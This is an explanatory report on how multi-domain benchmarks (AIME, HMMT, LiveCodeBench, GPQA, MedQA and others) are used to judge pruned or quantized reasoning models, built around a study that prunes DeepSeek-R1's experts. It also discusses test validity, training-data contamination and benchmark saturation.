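# Testing reasoning language models across mathematics, coding, science, medicine, finance and agent tasks, and what the scores show about compressed models

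## The tests, the compression methods and the example study

A multi-domain benchmark suite is a set of tests from several fields, such as mathematics, programming, medicine and finance, that researchers run on the same language model and report together. Developers use these suites to advertise new models and to argue that a compressed model, a smaller or lower-precision version of an existing one, is as good as the original. If the two score about the same on every test, the compressed model looks like a cheaper replacement.

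Many of the models that people most want to compress are reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the "expert" sub-networks that make up most of DeepSeek-R1 and tested what was left on eight datasets covering mathematics, coding, science, medicine, finance and agent tasks.

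### What the tests ask of a model

Three of the eight datasets come from mathematics contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a qualifier for the US high-school olympiad. HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is harder. Both contests have 30 problems a year, each with one final answer. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual grading, which covers only the final answer and not the reasoning. The model puts its answer in a marked box, and a program extracts it and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the correct one.

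*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests coding with problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model reads a problem with a few sample inputs and outputs, then writes a program. The harness (the software that runs the model on each question and grades its answers) tries the program on about 17 hidden test cases per problem, and the program must pass all of them to get credit.

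GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* is a public implementation of the test's 198-question "Diamond" subset. The model ends each response with a letter from A to D, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

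The medical questions imitate or come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) collects them in a dataset whose American part has 1,273 test questions. Most describe a patient, ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a next examination, and offer four options. In one, a man has pain on urination, white blood cells in the urine and a negative urine culture, and the model has to pick chlamydia over lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis.

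FinanceIQ covers finance in the same multiple-choice format, but in Chinese. *CFinBench* (2024), which introduced a later Chinese finance test, reports that FinanceIQ has 7,173 questions in 36 categories. Because that was too many for Dong and colleagues, they drew 1,000 at random.

Unlike the other tests, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) requires the model to act as well as answer. It has eight environments, including a database, a card game and a web shop, but the example study uses only the operating-system one, which has 144 test tasks. In each round, the model types commands into a Linux machine and reads the output, with a default limit of eight rounds. For example, a model asked how many files are in a directory might list them, find that the harness has cut the long listing short, and then run a command that counts them. Scripts check whether the submitted answer, or the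 final state of the machine, is correct.

### How the scores work

None of these tests gives partial credit, so a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly in one try, commonly called pass@1. A language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so its answers can change between runs, and researchers often repeat a test and average the scores. Dong and colleagues ran the mathematics tests 32 times and most of the others five times. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.08% on AIME 2024, which is 740 correct answers out of 960 (30 problems, each run 32 times).

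People often compare a compressed model with the original by reporting its recovery, which is the compressed model's score divided by the original's. A compressed model that scores 60% where the original scored 80% has a recovery of 75%.

Interpreting recovery requires knowing the chance floor, which is the score a model would get by guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, that is 25%. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.91% on GPQA, so a compressed model that had lost all its scientific knowledge and guessed at random would still show a recovery of about 35%. A model that guessed on AIME or LiveCodeBench would score at or very near zero.

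### Why people compress models, and how

The main reason to compress a model is to save memory. DeepSeek-R1 takes about 1,500 GB with 16 bits per weight and about 750 GB with 8 bits, according to Dong and colleagues' conference slides. A server with eight Nvidia H800 chips has 640 GB, so even the 8-bit version needs two servers, which have to exchange data for every token they produce. A version that fits on one server needs half the hardware and avoids that exchange.

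Quantization stores the same weights with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, for instance the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To use them, a quantization method takes a group of weights, finds a common scale, divides by it and rounds. Suppose a group holds four weights:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale, 0.10 | Stored 4-bit number | Weight after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
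| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

The scale is the largest weight divided by 7. The four weights took 64 bits at 16-bit precision and now take 16, plus the bits for the scale, which a real method shares across a much larger group. Small rounding errors can add up because a network multiplies weights by inputs and sums the products. With inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 3, the original weights give 0.29 and the rounded ones give 0.20. Outliers make this worse. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero.

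A label such as W4A16 gives the precision of both sides of that multiplication, in this case 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes while it runs. At 4 bits, the weights of DeepSeek-R1 would take roughly 336 GB before overhead.

Pruning removes parts of a model, which can be single weights, whole layers or, in a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-R1, experts. An expert is one of many parallel sub-networks inside a layer. For each token, a small component called a router computes a gating score for each expert, and only the few experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's gating score and adds the results.

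This design saves computation but no memory, since the next token may need any of the experts. vLLM's *reap expert pruning*, the documentation of a public tool for removing experts, includes a model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which only 3.3 billion are active for a given token. The other 27 billion still have to stay in memory. Expert pruning permanently deletes some of the experts, and the router selects from the rest. A token that would have gone to a deleted expert goes to another one, which may not be able to handle it.

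Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's answers to many questions, often including the reasoning. Quantization and pruning start from the original model's weights and may need no further training. A distilled model can have a different architecture and training history, so there is less reason to assume that it fails on the same questions as the original.

Many quantization and pruning methods also need a calibration set, which is a sample of texts run through the original model to find which weights or experts matter. A quantization method can use the sample to choose the scales and rounding that change each layer's output least, while an expert-pruning method uses it to rank the experts. What the compressed model keeps therefore depends on the texts in the sample.

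### The example study

Dong and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1 relies heavily on different experts for different subjects. They tested this by deleting experts that ranked in the top 128 of a layer for one domain but for no other. Deleting the science-only experts lowered the model's GPQA score from 70.91% to 58.23%, while its AIME 2024 score fell by about one point and its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. In principle, someone who wants the model for a single field could therefore remove experts that serve the others.

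DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts for the router to choose from in each mixture-of-experts layer. The authors keep 128 or 64 of them and delete the rest. Trying out every possible set of 128 would take more than 10^75 evaluations per layer, so they rank the experts with a formula instead. Their method, EASY-EP, runs example questions and the original model's answers through the network once and gives each expert i in a layer this score:

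score(i) = Σₜ g(i,t) × ‖e(i,t)‖ × s(t)

The sum runs over the tokens t in the examples. The gating score g(i,t) is the weight that the router gave the expert for that token, and it is zero if the expert was not chosen. The next factor, ‖e(i,t)‖, is the length (L2 norm) of the expert's output vector. The product of these two factors is 0.6 for an expert with a gating score of 0.3 and an output of length 2, and 0.8 for an expert with a gating score of only 0.1 and an output of length 8, so the second expert ranks higher. The last factor, s(t), is larger the more the experts together change the model's internal representation of the token. For some tokens in some layers, the representations before and after are more than 99% similar, so the choice of expert hardly matters.

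The formula favors experts that add a lot to the output when the layer itself has a large effect. Both refinements mattered when only 64 experts were kept. The full formula left DeepSeek-R1 with 72.81% on AIME 2024 and 67.47% on GPQA, while gating scores alone left it with 2.67% and 20.20%. That last GPQA score is lower than random guessing would give, probably because the model often failed to give a usable answer.

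The calibration set has 25 examples per domain, mostly from an earlier edition or another portion of the same test. Adding examples changes the selection little, since the experts picked from 25 examples overlap by 93% with those picked from 10. Domain-specific pruning produces a separate model for each field, so the model that takes the coding test keeps experts chosen using coding examples. Mixed-domain pruning normalizes the expert scores from all six domains and averages them to produce one model for everything. Neither kind of model is trained further after pruning.

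These are some of the results for DeepSeek-R1, as pass@1 in percent:

| Test | Original, 256 experts | 128 experts, one domain | 128 experts, all six domains | 64 experts, one domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.08 | 79.17 | 75.94 | 72.81 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.32 | 61.11 | 57.63 | 42.51 |
| GPQA | 70.91 | 70.12 | 70.36 | 67.47 |

The paper's first main claim is that the pruned model performs comparably to the full one with only half the experts. This claim is based mainly on domain-specific pruning, where recovery ranges from about 97% of the full model's score on LiveCodeBench to 103% on AIME 2024. The paper's claim for the mixed version is weaker, that it retains over 90% of the original performance.

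They repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model of the same design that does not write long reasoning. Its average over the eight datasets was 54.08% with all experts, 54.12% after domain-specific pruning to 128 experts and 54.92% after mixed pruning to 128. With 128 experts chosen at random, the average was only 21.78%, so the pruned models' scores depend a good deal on how the experts are ranked. The non-reasoning model also lost less performance than DeepSeek-R1 under most of the pruning methods they compared. They suspect that pruning leaves a reasoning model's knowledge of its field intact but damages its ability to keep a long text on track. They say the pattern needs checking on more architectures.

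The second headline claim is that the pruned model with 128 experts has 2.99 times the full model's throughput, the number of tokens the system handles per second, under the same memory budget. The test used inputs and outputs of about a thousand tokens each and up to 32 requests at once. The full model ran on two eight-chip H800 servers and the pruned model needed only one, which accounts for part of the gain. With 64 experts, the factor was 4.33. Longer texts reduced the gain. With 128 experts, the factor fell to 2.91 when the outputs were four thousand tokens long and to 2.52 when the inputs were that long.

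Both claims appear in the abstract of the paper's current version, which is in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

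## Decide what the scores have to show

People use a table of scores like Dong and colleagues' to support three claims: that one model is better than another (ranking), that a compressed model is as good as its original (equivalence), and that a model is good enough for some use, such as giving medical advice (fitness). A benchmark suite can supply most of the evidence for a ranking claim, some for an equivalence claim and very little for a fitness claim.

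### What each claim needs

To rank two models, a tester has to give both the same questions under the same conditions and find a difference too large to be chance. The tester also has to specify what the better model is better at. A model that leads on AIME is better at contest problems with a single final answer, but showing that it is better at mathematics in general takes more evidence.

To claim that a compressed model is equivalent to the original, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and then ask enough questions to rule out a larger one. Finding no clear difference is not enough, because the test may have had too few questions to detect one. Coverage also matters more than in a ranking, because anyone who replaces the original gets the compressed model's answers on every task, including the ones nobody tested. Dong and colleagues' eight datasets can show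 that pruning did little damage to contest mathematics, but they include no translation, long conversations or requests that a model should refuse.

Fitness depends on how a model performs with real users and inputs, and on the consequences of its mistakes. A model isn't necessarily fit for a job because it ranks highly or is equivalent to the original. The best model available may still be unsafe for patients, and a compressed model may perform as well as an original that was never fit for the job.

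### Content, construct and predictive validity

Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, since an exam score is also only indirect evidence of what a person can do. They use the term validity for the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI and quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

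A score can therefore support a narrow claim but not a broader one. A high GPQA score is nearly direct evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialized scientific questions in general, since those may cover other topics or come without answer options. It is even weaker evidence of a general ability to reason.

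A test has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses AIME as an example of how a test can fall short of this. Students take AIME without a calculator, so the exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score does not predict how well a model will handle arithmetic with larger numbers, which is difficult for language models. If compression damaged only that skill, the AIME score might not change.

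A construct is an ability or trait, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure and not another one. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a clear problem with BBQ, a popular test of social bias, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. One BBQ question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text does not say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly.

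To see whether BBQ accuracy reflects reasoning or bias, Desai and colleagues compared how different tests ranked the same models. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests.

Predictive validity is about whether a score forecasts performance in use. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, checked this for MedQA, the dataset of USMLE questions. They matched each question to ten patient records from a large academic medical center. In each record, the drug or diagnosis that was the correct exam answer also appeared in the physician's assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and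 the records:

| Model | MedQA questions | All patient cases | Cases matched to questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The last column would be close to 100% if a correct exam answer were a reliable sign of a correct clinical decision. For GPT-4 it is 29%, barely above the model's 28% on all cases. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero. Llama 3, for example, came second to last on the exam but first on the patient cases.

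These models are old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer when it read the real notes. Alaa and colleagues concede that matching questions to patients by a shared answer may be a poor method. But some of their reasons for the gap would apply to newer models too. Real notes come without answer options and contain a lot of irrelevant detail, and MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

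Matching the original's MedQA score therefore does not establish that a compressed model can advise patients. An equivalence claim is more useful to a hospital that already knows how well the original handles the hospital's own cases. It could run the compressed model on the same cases, and if the two perform equally well, much of the evidence for the original also applies to the compressed model.

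### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Few benchmark developers do this kind of checking. From 46,114 papers published at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, Bean and colleagues selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these papers using a fixed set of questions.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. About 78% defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% took questions from human exams or other existing sources, as the mathematics and medical tests in the example study do. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving these out is a particular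 problem for equivalence claims, which depend on ruling out a loss of a given size.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues examined how researchers designed and justified their benchmarks, while Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked the models so similarly that they may not measure separate abilities, which matters later for combining scores. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests were more likely to rank models alike if they had the same scoring format (coefficient 0.275) than if they were supposed to measure the same concept (0.138).

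This raises a modest doubt about the example suite. Science, medicine and finance are all multiple choice there, so a model that scores well on all three may do so partly because of the shared format. The doubt is modest because the format effect was strongest for tests that use another language model as the judge, and none of the suite's six domains is normally graded that way. Desai and colleagues also left out tests with more than one turn, so their results do not cover agent tasks.

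### Whether imperfect tests can still track progress

One reply is that a flawed test can still put models in the right order. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that combining the many mathematics benchmarks should give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them. Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a new training method raises scores on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new tasks as well. They add that a test can usefully predict performance on another task even if nobody agrees on which ability the test measures.

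Someone who only wants to know which of two quite different models is stronger can learn a lot from an imperfect suite. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides good evidence for this. It analyzed a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, including GPQA and four tests meant to resemble paid work. Every pair of benchmarks had a positive rank correlation, and the average was 0.79.

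The reply works less well for compressed models, because much of the agreement between tests comes from newer and larger models being better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Kearns found a dominant factor in an older leaderboard that appeared to reflect model size. A compressed model has the same release date as its original and mostly the same training, so those differences cannot make the tests agree when the two are compared.

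Compression can also damage one ability and spare another, as happened when Dong and colleagues deleted DeepSeek-R1's science-only experts. A high mathematics score usually goes with a high science score in ordinary models, but it may be weak evidence of how much science ability a pruned model has kept.

### When a label replaces the ability

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) say that researchers should explicitly define a loose concept such as "reasoning" before choosing a test for it, a step AI researchers usually skip. Without a definition, readers have to guess what a score means from the test's name, and even specialists sometimes guess wrong.

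*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how quantization affects reasoning models on five tests. One of them, GPQA-Diamond, consists of multiple-choice science questions. The abstract correctly lists it as a scientific benchmark, but the paper also describes it as testing the ability to "generate accurate mathematical proofs." The mistake probably comes from the test's full name, Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in which "Google-proof" means that the answers are hard to find with a web search. The mistake doesn't affect the scores, but a reader who trusted the description could conclude that a quantized model can still write proofs, which none of the five tests measured.

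In *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to write shorter reasoning, which is different from shrinking their weights. They cite AIME 2025 to the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Medicine, which has the same abbreviation. This is evidently a mistake, since they name the exam correctly a few lines later. They also say its 30 questions come from twenty-five years of exams, although a single year has 30 problems.

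Their interpretation of the AIME results is a bigger problem than the citation. They sampled 256 answers to each problem and calculated how often at least one of k attempts would be correct, for k up to 128. The results were almost identical before and after compression, so they inferred that shorter reasoning does not reduce a model's underlying knowledge or creative problem-solving potential. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 30 contest problems, and their compressed 7-billion-parameter model did worse on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, where its score fell from 91.6% to 88.1%.

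Replacing a label such as "science" with "198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry" would prevent many of these mistakes.

### A claim that can fail

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, lists three questions to ask about any such claim: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. "The compressed model performs comparably" is too vague to answer the first question well, because it is hard to think of a result that would clearly contradict it.

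Suppose a company wants to run DeepSeek-R1 on one server instead of two and use it to write short, self-contained programs. It could test this claim:

> DeepSeek-R1 with 128 experts per layer, chosen using examples from all six domains, solves new contest-style programming problems at a rate no more than 3 percentage points below the full model's. Each model gets one attempt per problem, no tools, and the same prompt, sampling settings and output limit.

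The tolerated loss of 3 points means three more failures per hundred problems, and the company has to decide whether saving a server is worth that. Liu and colleagues call a loss of up to 1 point lossless, 1 to 3 points fair and 3 or more risky. These classes are a reasonable starting point, but the researchers introduced them to make results easier to interpret, and a company whose errors are expensive may need a stricter limit. The company should set its limit before running the test so that it can't choose one to fit the result.

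Dong and colleagues' results count against this claim. On LiveCodeBench, the mixed-domain version scored 5.69 points lower than the full model. Its recovery was 91%, however, which fits their looser claim of over 90%.

The version pruned for coding alone lost only 2.21 points, which is within the limit. But its true loss could still be more than 3 points, and the company would need enough data to rule that out before treating the models as equivalent. If its programmers mostly edit a large existing codebase, it also needs a different test, because LiveCodeBench tests writing new programs from scratch.

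## Choose the mathematics and coding tests

A good test for comparing a compressed model with its original has problems that the original did not see in training and that it solves only some of the time. Contests such as AIME, HMMT and the ones behind LiveCodeBench supply new problems every year or every week. But many models have trained on the older problems, and the best models now solve nearly all of them, old or new. A tester therefore has to choose which edition or period of problems to use, as well as which test.

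### How the mathematics contests work

An editorial board at the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) prepares the AIME problems, according to its *American Invitational Mathematics Examination I* (2020). Students have three hours for 15 problems, which get roughly harder as the exam goes on. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The median participant solves five or six problems. Through 2026 there were two versions a year, AIME I and AIME II, which together make up the usual 30 problems. MAA plans to drop the second version in 2027, so each year from then on will probably supply only 15.

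Harvard and MIT students write the HMMT problems. The February tournament has individual tests in algebra, geometry and combinatorics. HMMT's *November vs. February* puts the February tournament's difficulty between the middle of AIME and a national olympiad. AI researchers generally use 30 problems with a final answer and leave out the team round, in which students write proofs.

Short answers make both contests easy to grade. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026*, a public implementation of the latest AIME, only has to compare two whole numbers. HMMT answers can include fractions and square roots, so a grading program has to recognize that 1/√2 and √2/2 are equal. With only 30 problems, one grading error changes a run's score by 3.3 points. Balunovic and colleagues therefore have a language model check the answers as well, and they inspect the response by hand when the two results differ.

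A test with few problems also takes fewer tokens to run, which matters for models that write long reasoning. In Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard from an evaluation company, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 10,000 tokens per problem. At that length, running 30 problems 32 times, as Dong and colleagues did, takes nearly 10 million tokens. A test with a thousand problems would use about that many in a single run. However, a score from 30 problems is noisy even after many runs.

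A correct final answer does not show that the reasoning was correct. A model can guess from a pattern in a few small cases, or try every possibility where a student would need an argument. Balunovic and colleagues had experts grade full proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and compared the results with four final-answer contests. GPT-5 averaged 91% on final answers but earned 38% of the points for its proofs. Grok 4 got 90% and 12%. The proof scores were inflated because, for each proof it submitted, a model wrote 32 attempts and chose the one it judged best. One grader estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without that step.

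Part of the gap exists because Olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, and the results come from 2025 models. Still, if compression made a model worse at justifying its steps but left most of its final answers intact, AIME and HMMT scores would not show the damage.

### How LiveCodeBench grades programs

Jain and colleagues collect problems from regular programming contests and record the date of each one. The version in their paper has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. They left out problems they expected to be too hard for even the best models of the time, as well as problems with several acceptable outputs, which a grader cannot check against one stored answer.

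LiveCodeBench has four tasks: writing a program, repairing a faulty one after seeing the error, predicting what a given program will output, and working out the correct output from the problem description alone. People who report a "LiveCodeBench score" usually mean the first task. Models that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, with correlations above 0.88, but repair does not help all models equally. On medium problems, it raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 24.5% to 36.9% and Gemini-Pro's only from 8.5% to 9.4%. Someone who wants a compressed model for debugging should run the repair task too.

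The quality of the hidden test cases depends on the contest site. LiveCodeBench uses the test cases that AtCoder publishes. LeetCode doesn't publish its test cases, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate inputs according to each problem's rules. For some recent problems, they also added inputs that had caused submissions to fail on LeetCode. Nearly half of the 511 problems therefore rely mostly on test cases that the contest organizers did not write.

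Generated inputs can miss unusual cases. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts its comparison from zero. It gives the right answer unless every number is negative. If a generator draws ten random numbers, each with a 50% chance of being negative, all ten will be negative about once in a thousand lists. Seventeen such lists would catch the mistake less than 2% of the time. A well-written generator would include a list of only negative numbers on purpose, but one written by a language model may leave out some cases like this.

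*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says that LiveCodeBench's faults include weak test cases that let wrong programs pass. Jain and colleagues note that when other researchers added more test cases to HumanEval, an older coding test, some scores fell by up to 8%.

Weak test cases raise the scores of both models in a comparison, but not necessarily by the same amount. If compression mainly makes a model fail more often on special cases, weak tests will hide much of the loss in accuracy.

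A LiveCodeBench score also depends on the dates of the problems. The coding model Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems from May 2023 to January 2024 but 28.3% of those from February 2024 on. That 8.2-point difference is larger than the 5.69 points that DeepSeek-R1 lost when Dong and colleagues pruned it for all six domains. The later problems may have been harder, or Codestral may have trained on some of the earlier ones. Either way, comparing a compressed model's score on one release with the original model's published score on another could show a loss that did not happen or hide one that did. It is safest to run both models on the same problems.

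### Evidence that models have seen the problems

AIME problems appear on many websites soon after the exam, so they easily end up in training data. To look for signs of this, Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using students' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. A model should rank at about the same percentile of students on both exams. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 scores, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40%.

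The adjustment is imperfect because problems that are hard for students may not be equally hard for models. But the gap was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. Contamination explains this better than a difference in difficulty does.

Jain and colleagues found an even clearer case in coding. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. GPT-4o also scored lower on LeetCode problems published after November 2023, when its training data ends. GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop, which suggests that the later problems weren't simply harder. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady. The monthly LeetCode scores are rough because there were fewer than 20 problems a month, but a fall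 from 60% to nearly zero is too large to be explained by the small sample.

For a compression study, the original model's training cutoff matters more than the age of the test. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before AIME 2025, so its training data cannot have included that exam, though it could have included AIME 2024. Dong and colleagues' most striking result, 103% recovery after pruning for mathematics, is on AIME 2024.

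Choosing recent problems protects only against the model having seen those exact problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT 2025 problem online, though these were mostly easy and had little effect on the scores. Developers can also use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model or tune its training settings, which raises the score even if no problem enters the training data. When a company does not publish a training cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is cautious but discards some problems the model never saw.

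A new test's protection against training exposure is also temporary. AIME 2026 is new to any model released in 2025, but a model trained in the summer of 2026 may well have been trained on its problems. Compression can add further exposure if the calibration set or any later training includes test problems.

### Whether compression removes memorized answers first

A compressed model starts with whatever the original model learned, including any test answers. Jain and colleagues describe the same thing happening in ordinary training, where contest problems in the training data of DeepSeek's base model affected every model the company built on it.

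Memorized answers could bias a comparison between a model and its compressed version in either direction. If compression erases memorized answers before it damages general skill, the score on an old test will fall by more than the model's ability does. If memorized answers survive better than skill, the score will fall by less. The first could happen because a calibration set of worked solutions may favor weights that the model uses for many problems over weights that help it recall a single answer. The second could happen because the model may have seen a famous problem hundreds of times and stored its answer in a way that is hard to erase. The studies of AIME and LiveCodeBench contamination do not show which happens, because they compare different models rather than a model with its compressed version.

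A tester can check by running both models on problems from before and after the original's cutoff. These invented scores show what each kind of damage might look like:

| Model | Problems before the cutoff | Problems after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 70% |
| Compressed, mainly lost memorized answers | 71% | 69% |
| Compressed, mainly lost skill | 78% | 60% |

The second-row model looks badly damaged on the old problems but is nearly as good as the original on new ones. On the new problems, the third-row model has lost 10 points, although it looks fine on the old ones. Comparing losses within each column partly corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems. With 30 problems a year, though, only a large difference between the two losses would be distinguishable from chance, so it is better to combine several contests on each side of the cutoff.

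The right-hand column matters more for the decision, because a company's own problems will rarely be ones whose answers the compressed model has memorized.

### Scores in late 2026

These contests are now too easy to separate the strongest models. When Vals AI last updated its AIME leaderboard, in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13% and eleven other entries were above 95%. Vals AI has since archived the test and no longer runs new models on it. That leaderboard used the 2024 and 2025 exams, but the 2026 exam is no harder for the best models. By November 2026, LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, which collects scores from various sources, listed 35 models with scores from 29.3% to 99.2%.

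In programming contests too, the best models of mid-2025 already reached the medal thresholds of past international olympiads and college world finals, according to *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025). LiveCodeBench deliberately leaves out the hardest contest problems, so it can hardly distinguish between the much stronger models of late 2026.

Even on FrontierMath, a private collection of very hard problems that require research-level knowledge, scores have little room to rise. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

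The situation is different for small open models, which people can run and compress themselves. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and HMMT February 2025. The models averaged 53.5% over the four contests with their reasoning mode on and 15.8% with it off.

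### Why a saturated test can still detect damage

A test that cannot rank the best models can still be useful for a weaker one. In a simple model from exam theory, the chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. Suppose that all the problems in a test are equally difficult and that compression lowers a by 0.5. The effect on the score depends on where the original started:

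| Original's score | Compressed model's score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.7% | 1.3 |
| 77% | 67.0% | 10.0 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 |

On a 30-problem test, a loss of 1.3 percentage points is less than half a problem. A model that starts at 98% can lose some ability and still answer almost every question correctly. Scores near the top also vary less by chance, but not by enough to make up for the smaller drop in score. Real tests mix easy and hard problems, which reduces this effect.

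In Balunovic and colleagues' study, a harder contest also showed a larger gap between two models. GLM 4.5 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 and GPT-5 scored 95.0%. On CMIMC, a harder contest from Carnegie Mellon University, they scored 71.3% and 90.0%. If GLM 4.5 had been a compressed version of GPT-5, AIME alone would have made them look almost equivalent.

Li and colleagues' Qwen3 models, by contrast, were in the range where damage strongly affects AIME and HMMT scores. In one experiment, they trained the models to imitate copies of themselves with reasoning mode switched off. The models' average score fell from 53.5% to 36.6%, and their responses became 26% shorter. This shows that AIME and HMMT scores can reflect a loss of reasoning in models of this size, although the experiment changed the models' training and did not compress them.

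A model may also score in the middle range because it is unreliable, even if it has the skill to solve the problems. In a 2025 analysis of competition problems, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved just over two thirds of the problems at one difficulty level on a single try, but solved every one at least once in four tries. Problems that a model solves only some of the time are particularly useful for detecting compression damage, because a slightly weaker model will fail them more often. A tester can find them by running the original model several times.

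The test in the table's last row has the opposite problem: it is so hard that the original model's score has little room to fall. *LiveCodeBench Pro* sorts its problems by the rating at which a human contestant would have a 50% chance of solving them. When Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on them, it solved 56.3% of the easy problems, 9.9% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. A tester is likely to learn much about a compressed R1 only from the easy problems.

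### Choosing a replacement

The developers of MathArena, which Balunovic and colleagues introduced for new contests, have moved on to research mathematics. They still offer the contests but list them as deprecated. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes three replacement tests, with problems dated as late as September or October 2026. ArXivMath has 387 questions with a final answer (157 active), and BrokenArXiv has 415 questions that measure reliability (163 active). A language model grades the answers to both. ArXivLean has 140 problems (53 active) that require a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

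These tests suit strong models better than AIME does, but they have drawbacks. A language model that grades answers can make mistakes, and on hard problems those mistakes can hide real differences between the models tested. Lean avoids this, but a compressed model might fail ArXivLean because it has become worse at writing Lean rather than at mathematics. ArXivMath, the final-answer test, may not stay hard for long, since LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5 at 91.3% on the June 2026 set of 49 problems.

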